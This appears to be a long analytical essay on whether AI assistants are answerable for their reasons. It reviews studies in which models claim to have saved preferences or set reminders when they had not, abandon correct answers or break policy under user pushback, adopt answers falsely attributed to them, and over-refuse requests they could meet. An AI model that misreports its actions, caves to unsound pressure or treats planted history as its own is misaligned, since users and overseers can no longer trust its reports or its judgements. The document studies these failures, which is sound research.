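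With no tools and no information about what the software could do, four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses. In 37.2% they made an empty commitment, and in 8.7% they claimed to have done something they hadn't, such as setting a reminder. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed less often, in 4.4% of responses, mostly because it told users what it couldn't do. The smaller models failed most often, in 82% of responses, when the user asked them to remember something for next time. When they were given a memory tool, 10.4% of responses still told the user that a preference had been saved when the model had saved nothing.

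Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the smaller models: describing the software's limits in the system prompt, adding instructions on when to use a tool and when to decline, and having a checker examine each reply and the model rewrite any that failed. The table gives the change in percentage points. Over-refusal means declining a request that the assistant could have met.

| Remedy | Failures, no tools (45.9% before) | Failures, with scheduler (14.8% before) | Over-refusal, with scheduler |
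|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the limits | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The overall rates depend on the choice of requests. The researchers wrote just over half of them from templates, and on real commands to voice assistants the smaller models failed only 26.2% of the time. The automatic checker also flagged some harmless replies. Allowing for this, the researchers estimate that the true rate behind the 45.9% figure is at least 31.5%. The checker, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own replies.

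The study measures whether an assistant could keep its promise, but not whether it would. When a scheduler was available, the researchers checked whether the model called it, but not whether it set the right time. The definition also assumes that the assistant is the one bound by the promise. A tenant who reads "I'll remind you tomorrow" on her landlord's website may reasonably think that the landlord has promised, and the landlord has staff who could send the reminder. A promise can also bind someone who is unable to keep it. A plumber who books two appointments for the same time can't keep both, but he still owes an apology to the customer he misses.

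### The same notes under a different model

Companies regularly replace the model behind an assistant while keeping the assistant's instructions and stored notes. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested whether the assistant still behaves the same way afterward. They wrote a persona for a workplace assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable, and a short memory file describing three occasions on which it had resisted pressure to cut corners. They gave both to three open-weight models, GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and ran each model without them for comparison.

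In each run, the researchers asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, gave it a multiple-choice scenario from one of 12 regulated fields, and then pushed back against its choice. Across 5,760 runs, a separate model rated every opening statement as a strong or absolute commitment to following policy. After the pushback, though, GLM chose an option that broke the policy in 6.2% of its runs with the persona and memory, DeepSeek in 5.5% and Gemma in 2.9%.

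These lapses took place within a single conversation, with the model's own commitment still in its context. A model can therefore have a record of its commitment and still fail to act on it. Some of the lapses may have been honest mistakes, since a person who sincerely intends to follow the rules can still misread one. But the models' opening statements were all equally firm, so they could not be used to predict which model would comply most often.

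Moving the notes from one model to another changed compliance in some cases. It differed by 3.3 percentage points between GLM and Gemma and by 2.5 between Gemma and DeepSeek, though the second difference was barely statistically significant. GLM and DeepSeek were too close to tell apart. The persona and memory raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points and had no clear effect on the other two. Compliance did not clearly change for any of the three when a further instruction told the model that its infrastructure had changed but its identity and values had not.

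An association that changed its assistant's model could therefore keep every file, yet the files might influence the new assistant less. How the files are written may matter too. Kang and colleagues cite an experiment by Goyal and Ray in which notes with a fixed set of fields carried over reliably to a new model, while compressed notes in ordinary language shifted accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points. A log of commitments might therefore work better as a list of who owes what to whom, and until when, than as a summary of the conversation.

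The study did not test whether a model keeps a commitment it has made. The researchers had invented the first-person memories that each model read, and none of the three models had ever turned down the manager described in the file. Gemma followed the memories more closely than the others did, but that can't show that it had taken on the commitments as its own, because there was no earlier commitment to take on. A better test would give an assistant a true record of what it had told one tenant and see whether it kept to it with the next, including when the next tenant gave it a good reason to change its mind.

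## How models respond when their reasons are challenged

An assistant that changed its mind whenever a tenant objected would be no more answerable than one that never changed its mind. The tenant's point about the public meeting is a sound objection, so the assistant should change its answer. If she had only said she was sure the man wouldn't mind, the assistant should have kept refusing. A count of changed answers therefore means little unless we also know which challenges justified a change.

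Suppose researchers put 100 sound challenges and 100 unsound ones to two models. Model A revises its answer after 80 of the sound challenges and 60 of the unsound ones. Model B revises after 30 and 10. Overall, A changes its answer 70% of the time and B 20%, so A looks like a pushover and B looks steady. But in both models, a sound challenge is more likely to produce a revision than an unsound one by the same 20 percentage points. We can call this difference discrimination:

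discrimination = P(revise | sound challenge) − P(revise | unsound challenge)

A person would score 100 points if she always yielded to good objections and never to bad ones, and zero if she ignored the content of the objections, however often she changed her mind.

Both rates are still needed, because the difference between them doesn't show which kind of mistake a model tends to make. A errs mainly by giving way to bad objections (60 of them), and B by ignoring good ones (70). A tenant with a good case would rather deal with A, but a complainant who wants his name kept private would rather other people dealt with B.

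Researchers also have to decide what counts as a revision. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) counts switching to a wrong answer separately from dropping an answer without adopting another, because merging the two can reverse the result of a comparison. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the two models switched from right answers to wrong ones after about 42–43% of challenges, but the same challenges moved them from wrong answers to right ones only 12.5–14% of the time. Most questions have several wrong answers and one right one, so a model that changed its answers at random would also switch from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

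### Challenges that give no reason

The simplest challenge is to ask whether the model is sure. *Are You Sure?* (2023) tried this on ten models and found that many leaned towards one label. When judging whether a summary was consistent with its source, eight of the ten changed "consistent" to "inconsistent" more often than the reverse. The researchers suggest the models were being cautious. If so, some of the changes reflected a general preference for the safer label rather than a view about the particular summary.

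Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, compared asking a model whether it is sure with telling it that it is wrong. Six older models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, were genuine. The title refers to AI agents, but the models had no tools and took part only in short conversations. They changed 4–11% of their answers when told "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer" and 15.5–34% when the user said "I think you're wrong" and asserted the opposite.

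The user's assertion was true whenever the model had been wrong, so Jittham's figures let us estimate how well each model distinguished true assertions from false ones. By this estimate, o3 gave up about 24.5% of both its right and its wrong answers. The other five models gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. DeepSeek V3, for example, gave up 53% of its right answers and 13% of its wrong ones. These estimates are rough because Jittham's results are inconsistent. The reported changes imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points on average, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3.

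Neither challenge gave the models a reason, but learning that someone disagrees can still justify rechecking an answer. Rechecking should turn up more mistakes among wrong answers than among right ones, so the models could still have discriminated between the two.

### Holding firm and accepting correction

In September 2026, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues ran a much larger test of this kind on ten models that can read images (*Geometric Parrots*). A program drew each image, such as a gear train or a stack of blocks, and worked out the right answers to the questions about it. After a model answered, the user either asserted a different answer, with or without a reason, or said only that the answer might be different. The asserted answer was false if the model had been right and true if the model had been wrong. In a control condition, the user only asked for a final answer, and the researchers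 subtracted the changes this produced. The table gives the remaining effect in percentage points.

| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.2 | 15.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 10.8 | 28.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.2 | 35.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.9 | 58.4 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 49.2 | 45.0 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 49.5 | 49.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62.5 | 39.6 |
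| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.6 | 58.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66.4 | 53.3 |
| Inkling | 72.8 | 58.2 |

Holding firm when right and accepting correction when wrong are clearly separate tendencies. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol abandoned right answers about equally often, but Sol accepted far more corrections. Gemini held firmest and accepted the fewest corrections, partly because the measure subtracts errors that a model also fixes when the user only asks for a final answer, and Gemini fixed about 22% of its errors that way. A test that challenged only right answers would rank Gemini first, but Sol was best at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its rate of accepting corrections exceeded its rate of abandoning right answers by about 20 points. This difference was negative for six of the ten models, including Claude Opus 5, which was less than one point below zero.

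Jawaid and colleagues advise against combining the two rates because they come from different sets of questions. The questions a model gets wrong are usually the ones it finds harder, so it may also be less able to see that a correction is right. All ten models accepted the fewest corrections on questions about what would happen if part of the scene changed, which were among the hardest. The differences therefore reflect the difficulty of the questions as well as how the models treat challenges.

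The models did much better in a second experiment, in which they read replies from three supposed peers who all gave the same answer and short justification. Claude Opus 5 corrected 82% of its errors and abandoned 16% of its right answers, again after subtracting a control. Even GPT-5.6 Luna, the model worst at distinguishing its errors from its right answers, corrected 84% and abandoned 61%. The peers were equally unanimous whether they were right or wrong, so unanimity alone can't explain why the models changed wrong answers more often than right ones. The models may have checked the justifications against the image, or they may have been less confident where they had made mistakes.

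### Arguments for wrong answers

A challenge that includes an argument tests answerability better than a bare contradiction. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. When a model answered a question correctly in a fresh session, the researchers showed it one of these arguments, introduced only as reasoning that supported another choice. They switched off the models' reasoning modes.

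Qwen3.5-35B gave up 17.5% of its right answers, GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B gave up 97.3%. The length of the argument had little effect on average, with models giving way to 48.4% of one-sentence arguments and 50.2% of ten-sentence ones. The two smaller Qwen models gave way about ten points more often to the long arguments, while the three steadiest models, if anything, gave way less. The model reading an argument accounted for 76.7% of the variation, compared with 12.0% for the model that wrote it. The steadiest models tended to write the most persuasive arguments.

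In some runs, the researchers added a note saying that the model had written the argument itself in an earlier session. With the note, every model gave way more often, by 7.1 points on average and 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B. The note was true but left out that the researchers had told the model to argue for a wrong answer.

Every argument in the study supported a wrong answer, so a model that never changed its answer would have had a perfect score. The study therefore can't measure whether models can tell good arguments from bad ones. It can also be hard to say what a sound argument is. An argument for an unpopular moral view may contain no clear mistake, unlike an argument for a wrong sum, which must contain one that a careful reader could find. Models changed their answers 20.9% of the time in elementary mathematics and 80.8% of the time on moral disputes.

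### Distance and numbers in moral dilemmas

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, studied only questions with no agreed answer. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm, and asked for an answer from 1 (strongly favouring one option) to 7 (strongly favouring the other). They measured how probable each number was before and after a challenge. These probabilities aren't available for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they estimated them from 20 sampled answers. The experiments show what led a model to revise its answer, but not whether it was right to do so.

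In the first study, Wang and Koch reminded each model of its answer and then argued for a position on the other side of the scale. Six of the eight models moved 31–50% of the way towards a position one or two steps from their own, but only 7–24% of the way towards one at least four steps away. DeepSeek-V3.2 moved further towards distant positions, and distance made little difference to Qwen-2.5. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for each argument's persuasiveness, as rated by another model. It mostly disappeared when they asked 17 factual questions instead.

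Wang and Koch treat this as a bias, because a view's distance from one's own is no evidence against it. That seems too strict. A single argument often justifies a small change of view but seldom a reversal, so a person who weighed arguments well might show much the same pattern.

In their third study, on group pressure, four instances of the same model discussed a dilemma, and the researchers assigned positions to three of them. They then checked how often the fourth's confidence in its original answer fell below 50%. With all three against it, this happened in 41.5% of trials for the five more capable models and in 91.5% for Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5. With one ally and two opponents, the figures were 7.3% and 69.1%. The opponents' agreement was not evidence that they were right, because they were copies of one model arguing for positions the researchers had chosen. Disagreement from several people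 can be good evidence if they have judged independently, and the fourth instance had no obvious way of finding out that its opponents had not.

### An answer the model never gave

In their second study, Wang and Koch falsely told each model that it had already given a particular answer to a dilemma. They picked a number that the model had not favoured and wrote "Note that your previous answer was X" beside the dilemma. If the model then assigned this number a higher probability than the one it had originally favoured, they counted it as adopting the planted answer. In other runs, they attributed the answer to the user or another AI, or just told the model to consider it. The table shows how often each model adopted the planted answer.

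| Model | Attributed to the model | Attributed to the user | Attributed to another AI | Told to consider it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61.2% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 44.1% | 17.2% | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.2% | 60.8% | 48.8% | 54.5% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 40.7% | 12.8% | 13.9% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.3% | 14.1% | 10.3% | 53.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.2% | 12.2% | 6.8% | 53.8% |
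| Phi-4 (14B) | 17.6% | 17.6% | 10.2% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.2% | 10.7% | 7.9% | 84.8% |

All eight models adopted an answer more often when it was presented as their own than as another AI's. In a smaller test with four models, the effect came mainly from the word "your", though only GPT-4o and Qwen-3.7-Max showed it clearly. The last five models in the table resisted the false history much better than the first three, but they often adopted an answer when told to consider it.

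Qwen-2.5 adopted the answer every time, even though it came with no reasons. It can be reasonable to give some weight to your own earlier answer, since you may have thought about it for longer or known something you have forgotten.

The researchers then argued for the model's original choice. In cases where a model had adopted the planted answer, seven of the models still preferred it 26–47% of the time, and Qwen-2.5 did so 86% of the time. Wang and Koch compare this to the way people stick to positions they have taken. However, the counterargument came in an independent request that repeated the dilemma and the false line, so the model was apparently reading the line afresh rather than standing by anything it had said earlier.

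These results bear on Leighton's requirement that a system identify earlier reasoning as its own. The models treated an answer as theirs because a line of text attributed it to them. The officer with the diary could make the same mistake if someone forged an entry in her handwriting, and people in the choice-blindness experiments defended faces they hadn't chosen. So a speaker can be fooled about what she said and still own what she did say. But if the officer discovered the forgery, she would no longer have to answer for the entry, even if she agreed with it. Wang and Koch's models had no way to check whether an answer was theirs. A test of ownership would have to give a model both true and false records, along with a reliable log, and see whether it stopped defending the false records once the log showed they were false. Until then, a model's willingness to defend an earlier answer is poor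 evidence that it owns the answer.

### Challenges with no good reply

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, asked whether there were any claims that models would refuse to give up. They chose five: that the Earth is round, that the Apollo landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. Some challenges appealed to friendship and trust, while others argued that a model only repeats its training data and so knows nothing, used its earlier concessions against it, or criticised its habits of argument, but none of the challenges offered evidence against the claim itself.

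Every model eventually abandoned its position. The earlier models usually did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to trust were enough to persuade all of them. Some later models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted those appeals but changed their positions in response to the sceptical arguments and the criticism of how they argued. GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, then described how the horizon and the stars would look.

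The researchers counted a model as giving way if it did so in at least one run in five, and they counted suspending judgment as giving way. Their results show that people can talk each of these models out of an obvious truth, but not how often this would happen.

Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models have no bedrock and that it is "argument all the way down". The models defended their claims while they had rebuttals and gave them up when they ran out. In Brandom's game, an unanswered challenge removes a speaker's entitlement, but a speaker can also reply that the challenge is improper. If learning from other sources ruled out knowledge, it would count equally against everything the challenger believes about Spain, so it is no particular reason to doubt that Madrid is the capital. Many people would say that they couldn't refute the argument and would go on believing in Madrid. A housing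 assistant also needs to be able to keep its position without refuting every argument, because a tenant who argues that nobody really knows what privacy is has given it no reason to reveal a name.

### Recognising reasons and acting on them

The best-known account of responsiveness to reasons comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They argued that people are morally responsible for an action only if the mechanism that produced it, such as ordinary deliberation, is responsive to reasons. Such a mechanism needs both receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on them.

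Fischer and Ravizza required more for receptivity (recognising reasons) than for reactivity (acting on them). To be receptive, a person must recognise reasons in a pattern that others can understand, and some of these must be moral reasons. An officer who accepts that a man has made his name public if he announces it to 50 people, but not if he announces it to 500, has recognised one good reason but not in an understandable pattern. To be reactive, it is enough that the same mechanism would lead her to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation. This is why weak-willed people, who see what they should do and don't do it, are still responsible.

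A model whose reasoning trace stays correct while its answer changes seems to be receptive to reasons without reacting to them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes an older Gemini model that did this without being challenged, reasoning correctly until it gave the wrong final yes or no. Almost any current model would pass the weak test of reactivity, because it sometimes acts on a good objection. But that test suits questions about blame, where it matters that the person could have done better. The tenant wants an answer, so she needs a respondent that acts on good objections most of the time.

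The evidence on receptivity is less favourable. A model that accepts an argument from its supposed past self but rejects the same argument from another AI may be following a pattern, but one that has little to do with the argument. Fischer and Ravizza also required that the mechanism be the person's own. She makes it her own partly by coming to see herself as a fair target of praise and blame, and no experiment on changed answers tests for that.

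### People give way too

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group about a third of the time, and much less often when one other person dissented. The more capable models in Wang and Koch's study behaved similarly. Few people would count as answerable for their reasons if yielding to pressure ruled it out.

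This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a few cases of models giving in that models can't be answerable. It doesn't show that models respond to reasons as well as people do, because the experiments on models described here didn't put the same challenges to people. Sokol and colleagues predict that people who went through their script would more often concede the argument but keep the belief.

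Many of Asch's participants said afterwards that they had gone along with the group without believing the answers they gave. Such a person still has her own view, and may well share it with a friend who asks the next day. A model asked again the next day will often return to its original answer too, but only because the new conversation contains no trace of the pressure.

### The reason or its wording

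When a model accepts a sound objection, it may have grasped the reason or merely picked up the words. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) gives some grounds for suspecting the latter. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 200 trivia questions and got 81 wrong. When Tran told it that its answers were wrong without suggesting others, it fixed 12 errors and spoiled 71 right answers. When Tran simply stated an answer, the model mostly took it, fixing 57 of the 81 errors (70%) when given the right answer and spoiling 77 of the 119 right answers (65%) when given a wrong one.

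Tran also tested whether sentences from reference documents would correct errors that four open models still made when the question was repeated. The best sentence that contained the answer corrected 67–76% of these errors, and the best sentence that lacked it corrected at most 12%. The models may have copied the answer from the text, or they may have responded to the support the sentence gave. This result can't distinguish between the two, because a sentence that lacks the answer often gives no support for it either.

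A further experiment could vary the two independently. In the tenant's case, the challenges might include these:

| What the tenant says | Is it sound? | What a model that grasps the reason would do |
|---|---|---|
| He gave his name at the public meeting | Yes | Drop the appeal to privacy |
| He gave his name at the private meeting | No | Keep it |
| Fifty residents heard him say that he was the one who complained | Yes | Drop it |
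| You told me yesterday that his name was public (*the log shows that it didn't*) | No | Keep it and correct her |

The first two challenges differ by one word, and the third gives the same reason as the first in almost entirely different words. A model that reacted to wording would tend to treat the first two alike and the third differently. Researchers would need hundreds of such sets, with invented facts and a written policy that determines which objections are sound. They should also give the same sets to housing officers, to compare the models with people.

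The model should have to say whether the objection is sound before it revises, as one of the training designs in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) requires. Its verdicts would measure receptivity, and its revisions would show whether it acted on them. The researchers could then remove the reason for the revision by telling the model that the minutes name a different man. If the model had dropped its appeal to privacy because the name was public, it should now restore that appeal without being asked. Passing this test would not satisfy Sambrotta or Fenoglio, who deny that behaviour alone could show that a model is bound by its reasons.

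## Whether a speaker must have something to lose

If a housing officer gives a tenant a bad reason, the tenant may stop believing her, and her manager may reprimand her. A language model could handle every objection well and still have nothing at stake in what it says. Some philosophers think this alone rules it out as a speaker.

### The argument from sanctions

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, hold that a speaker can make assertions only if its outputs have a descriptive function and those it interacts with can sanction it.

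An output has a descriptive function if its job is to show how things are, as a fuel gauge's job is to show how much fuel is left. Butlin and Viebahn think a model that has only been pre-trained, or trained to predict text, fails this requirement. Models that developers have fine-tuned for correctness, or for "groundedness" (roughly, keeping to the sources supplied), may meet it. The housing assistant might therefore meet it if its developer trained it to report accurately what the complaints database contains. But a fuel gauge meets it too, and nobody thinks fuel gauges assert things, so whether an output is an assertion must depend mainly on the second requirement.

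Butlin and Viebahn think that even the fine-tuned models fail the second requirement, though people can still use them to make proxy assertions. They derive the requirement from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms. Spelled out, the reasoning might go like this:

1. Assertion has norms, such as a norm against saying what is false.
2. A practice has norms only if its participants can sanction those who break them.
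3. A sanction must be bad for whoever receives it.
4. The usual sanction for a bad assertion is a loss of credibility, and current models have no interests that this could harm.
5. So nobody can sanction a current model, and it cannot assert anything.

Williams and Bayne (2024) question this conclusion in *Chatting with Bots*. They argue that we should take seriously the view that current chatbots make some assertions, although they also find the objections weighty.

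In a keynote talk, Schlangen (2025) stated the second premise this way: "If it cannot have consequences when broken, it's not a commitment." For Schlangen, the consequences can range from mildly annoying someone to losing one's freedom. Roy (2026) adds a condition about time in *Words Without Consequence*, an essay for The Atlantic. In a passage quoted by MIT News, Roy writes that social sanctions, legal penalties and damage to reputation all presuppose "a continuous agent whose future can be made worse by what they say". A shared log of the assistant's reasons might supply some of that continuity, but it would not make any agent's future worse.

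To refute the fourth premise, someone would have to show that losing the tenant's trust harms the assistant itself, and it is hard to say what evidence could show this. A developer can train a model to protect its users' trust, but that doesn't show that losing it harms the model. A chess program protects its queen, and losing the queen isn't bad for the program. The second and third premises are more doubtful than the fourth.

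### A diagnosis that nobody answers for

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, also think that current AI systems lack a vulnerability that responsibility requires. Philosophers usually attribute responsibility gaps to the fact that nobody understood or controlled what the system did. Vallor and Vierkant reply that people often fail to understand or control their own conduct, for example when they are biased or tired, and we still hold them responsible. They think the distinctive problem with AI is that the people it harms are vulnerable to it, but nobody is vulnerable to them in return.

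They compare several versions of a mistaken diagnosis that leaves a patient permanently disabled. In one, a clinician made the diagnosis and can't say, even in hindsight, why she got it wrong. She still has to answer to the patient, and seeing how betrayed he feels may make her more careful. In another, an automated system made the diagnosis from test results the patient uploaded, and the medical professional involved belongs to a team that only checks samples of the system's diagnoses. Nobody on the team has met the patient, and it is unclear who owes him an answer. But if a single medic had invented, built and deployed the system, she would clearly owe him one, even if she understood the error no better than the team did.

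These cases are convincing about the need for an identifiable person but less so about the need for vulnerability, because the inventor differs from the team in both respects. If the inventor were fully insured, had no reputation to protect and felt nothing when the patient described his life now, she would still owe him an answer, though he would be less likely to get a good one. Vallor and Vierkant's own example of an airline desk agent shows that vulnerability isn't sufficient either. A stranded passenger can easily upset the agent, but she didn't cause the problem, can't fix it and often can't explain it.

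### Correction without pain

Suppose the association reports the second tenant's conversation to the developer, which retrains the model to withhold complainants' names. The model now behaves better, and as far as anyone knows, nothing has hurt it. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) count reform among the purposes of a sanction, along with deterrence, retribution and taking a faulty system out of use. A reprimand reforms an officer only if she minds it. If retraining reforms a model whether or not the model minds, the third premise may describe how people learn rather than what a sanction requires.

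Butlin and Viebahn could reply that the sanction must be available to those who deal with the speaker. The tenant can't retrain the model. She can complain or press a thumbs-down button, but the developer may not act on it. Retraining also works whether or not the complaint is fair, since the developer could just as easily train the model to give names out. Vallor and Vierkant cite the philosopher Per-Erik Milam's remark that an asteroid isn't responsible just because we can steer it away from the Earth. Training a model on the tenant's argument about the meeting, instead of rewarding refusals, might come closer to reproaching it. But the correction would affect only later conversations, after the one in which the assistant ignored her objection had ended.

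So retraining is a poor substitute for what the tenant can do to an officer, but it doesn't follow that every speaker must be open to harm. Suppose a recluse answers letters about local history. He wants his answers to be right but is content whatever anyone thinks of him or does to him. When a reader points out a wrong date, he checks it and sends a correction. It would be odd to say that he had never asserted anything. The practice of assertion might collapse if everyone were like him, but that wouldn't show that each speaker must have something to lose, as the argument requires.

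A defender of the third premise might say that being wrong is bad for the recluse because he cares about accuracy. The requirement is then much weaker, since a speaker needs only an aim that mistakes would frustrate. It is easier to imagine training giving a model such an aim than a reputation it minds losing. Brandom's theory allows an even weaker requirement, because losing entitlement to a claim changes the speaker's status whether or not the speaker feels it.

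Butlin and Viebahn's argument is also about assertion, and answerability may require less than assertion does. Shoemaker ties sanctions to accountability rather than answerability, and Darwall's second-personal competence doesn't depend on fearing a penalty. If models have nothing to lose, the tenant can't hold one accountable in the full sense, but that doesn't settle whether it can answer her objection.

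### Blaming models to improve them

Some philosophers justify blame by its effects on future conduct, and Gogoshin's *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021) applies this approach to machines. Suppose a man breaks a promise to help his friend move house because he wants to watch the end of a match in a bar. His friend's resentment makes breaking promises sting, rather than teaching him why they matter, which he already knew. Gogoshin concludes that blame and praise mainly condition behaviour, so a responsible agent need only reliably do what morality demands. People must be sensitive to the sting to become reliable, but a robot that reliably followed moral rules would qualify as responsible without that sensitivity.

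Vallor and Vierkant share the forward-looking approach but reject this conclusion. They think that holding people responsible is meant to develop moral agents, who must maintain their judgement as a mountain biker maintains her skills. When a machine's conduct improves, they attribute the improvement to the understanding of the people who design, use and regulate it.

Gogoshin's standard seems too low for answerability. A recording that refuses every request for a complainant's name follows the privacy rule more reliably than most officers do, but the tenant gains nothing by questioning it.

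In *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, the blogger timfduffy makes a forward-looking case for doing so that doesn't depend on sanctions. The post argues that language models already weigh moral considerations and would probably act on their values more consistently if people treated them as moral agents. It suggests putting arguments to this effect into training data. It opposes using responsibility to justify reward and punishment, partly because incentives work only while people control the models.

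That is a prediction about behaviour, and the post offers no experiment to support it. The post also leans towards holding the instance responsible, but the instance that gave out the name had probably finished before anyone could blame it, so any benefit would go to other instances that had done nothing wrong. By contrast, the man in the bar who learns to keep his promises is the same person his friend blamed. Even if the prediction is correct, it only gives us a reason to treat models as responsible, which could be a good idea whether or not they are.

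### What a serious apology requires

Vallor and Vierkant use "answering" broadly enough to include apologising and putting things right. If the officer had refused to give the first tenant the name and then given it to the second, an explanation might not satisfy the first tenant, who might want the officer to be sorry.

The philosopher Nick Smith lists twelve features of what he calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind. To give one, the officer would have to be the person actually responsible, describe accurately what happened, and accept responsibility for it. She would name the real wrong, treating the tenant unfairly, and not a smaller one such as replying slowly. She would say what principle made it wrong, and she and the tenant would both hold that principle. She would treat the tenant as a moral agent, regret what she had done unconditionally, and tell the tenant so directly.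 She would undertake to make amends and not do it again. She would also mean the apology and feel something appropriate, such as guilt. Smith regards this as an ideal, so an apology that lacks some of these features may still be genuine.

A bank's recorded apology for keeping you on hold is at the other extreme. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, call this a rote apology and argue that chatbots can offer nothing better, however elaborate the wording. In one of their examples, a user began a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by saying that an answer from the other day had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that", asked what the question had been about, and added that it wanted to help make things right. It had no way to tell what the earlier answer was, or whether it had given one.

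Magnus and colleagues give several reasons for their view. Apologising is an act, like announcing a verdict in court, so it requires the right standing as well as the right words. It also expresses first-person attitudes, which a chatbot doesn't acquire by copying other people's use of "I". An apology can repair a relationship only if both parties recognise each other as moral agents who can decide to change. Magnus and colleagues think chatbots lack the beliefs and intentions this requires, and often the memory. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified.

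Magnus and colleagues consider whether it could be useful to pretend that chatbots apologise. People who talk about Orion's belt are going along with a fiction, but it helps them find a part of the sky. Likewise, treating a chatbot's statements as assertions can help a user learn about the world. But Magnus and colleagues argue that a user who treats its apologies as real learns only how the imaginary speaker feels. They allow that this could change if a chatbot apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and declined to apologise when it had made none.

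Their claim that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions is one that Cappelen and Dever would reject, and whether the point about memory holds depends on the product. The observation about groundless apologies may be the most useful, because researchers can test it. One problem is that a chatbot loses nothing by apologising. An officer who admits that she was unfair may give the tenant grounds for compensation, so the tenant has some reason to think she means it.

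### Apologies between AI agents

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested when models apologise and what they do next. It used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the standard version, each player got 2 penalty points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got none and the cooperator got 10.

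The researchers told two copies of the same model how a round had gone. Each copy decided whether to send an apology of up to 30 words, saw what the other had decided, and then chose whether to cooperate in the next round. In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also offer compensation by taking over some of the other's penalty points. The researchers ran 8,640 of these short games in all.

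GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had defected, and rarely when they had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 often apologised for being exploited. In the first experiment, when the agents knew only about the latest round, it apologised in all 30 trials in which it had cooperated and its opponent had defected, and both copies then defected each time.

The table covers cases where the agent had defected against an opponent that cooperated. The first column of figures comes from the first experiment, and the other columns come from the second.

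| Model | Cooperated after apologising | Offered compensation | Cooperated after offering it | Both cooperated after the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 29 of 30 trials | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 8 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 14 of 30 | 36% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 30 of 30 | 60% | 3% |

In the first experiment, Claude cooperated more often after defecting if it had apologised. Without an apology, it cooperated only 41% of the time. After rounds in which both agents had defected, Mistral cooperated less often if it had apologised (49%) than if it hadn't (94%). Compensation didn't guarantee good behaviour either. In the second experiment, both Claude agents cooperated after 9 of the 16 apologies made without compensation, but after only 3 of the 14 made with it.

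Magnus and colleagues' description therefore fits Mistral much better than it fits GPT-5.5 or Gemini. The opponent already knew who had defected, but an apology from GPT-5.5 or Gemini also indicated what the agent was likely to do next, which is the kind of information that Magnus and colleagues said could make an apology worth having. This doesn't show remorse, and because the agents chose whether to apologise, the experiment can't show that apologising led to the cooperation. Confusion may explain some of the mismatches. One Claude agent, for example, proposed that both sides "cooperate" by picking the option that counted as defecting.

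The experiment also provides little evidence about agents with something to lose. No agent had played the round it apologised for, because the researchers had made up the result. The compensation was not real either, because although the agents saw the adjusted penalties before their next choice, the game ended with that choice and nobody collected the points.

### Ships, rivers and bonds

Leibo and colleagues suggest ways of giving an AI agent a stake. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can split up and confer as it finds useful, without first settling whether an AI is conscious. Their model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it did. Legal systems adopted this rule because shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies. An AI agent that earned enough to pay for its own servers might similarly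 outlive its owner and then harm someone.

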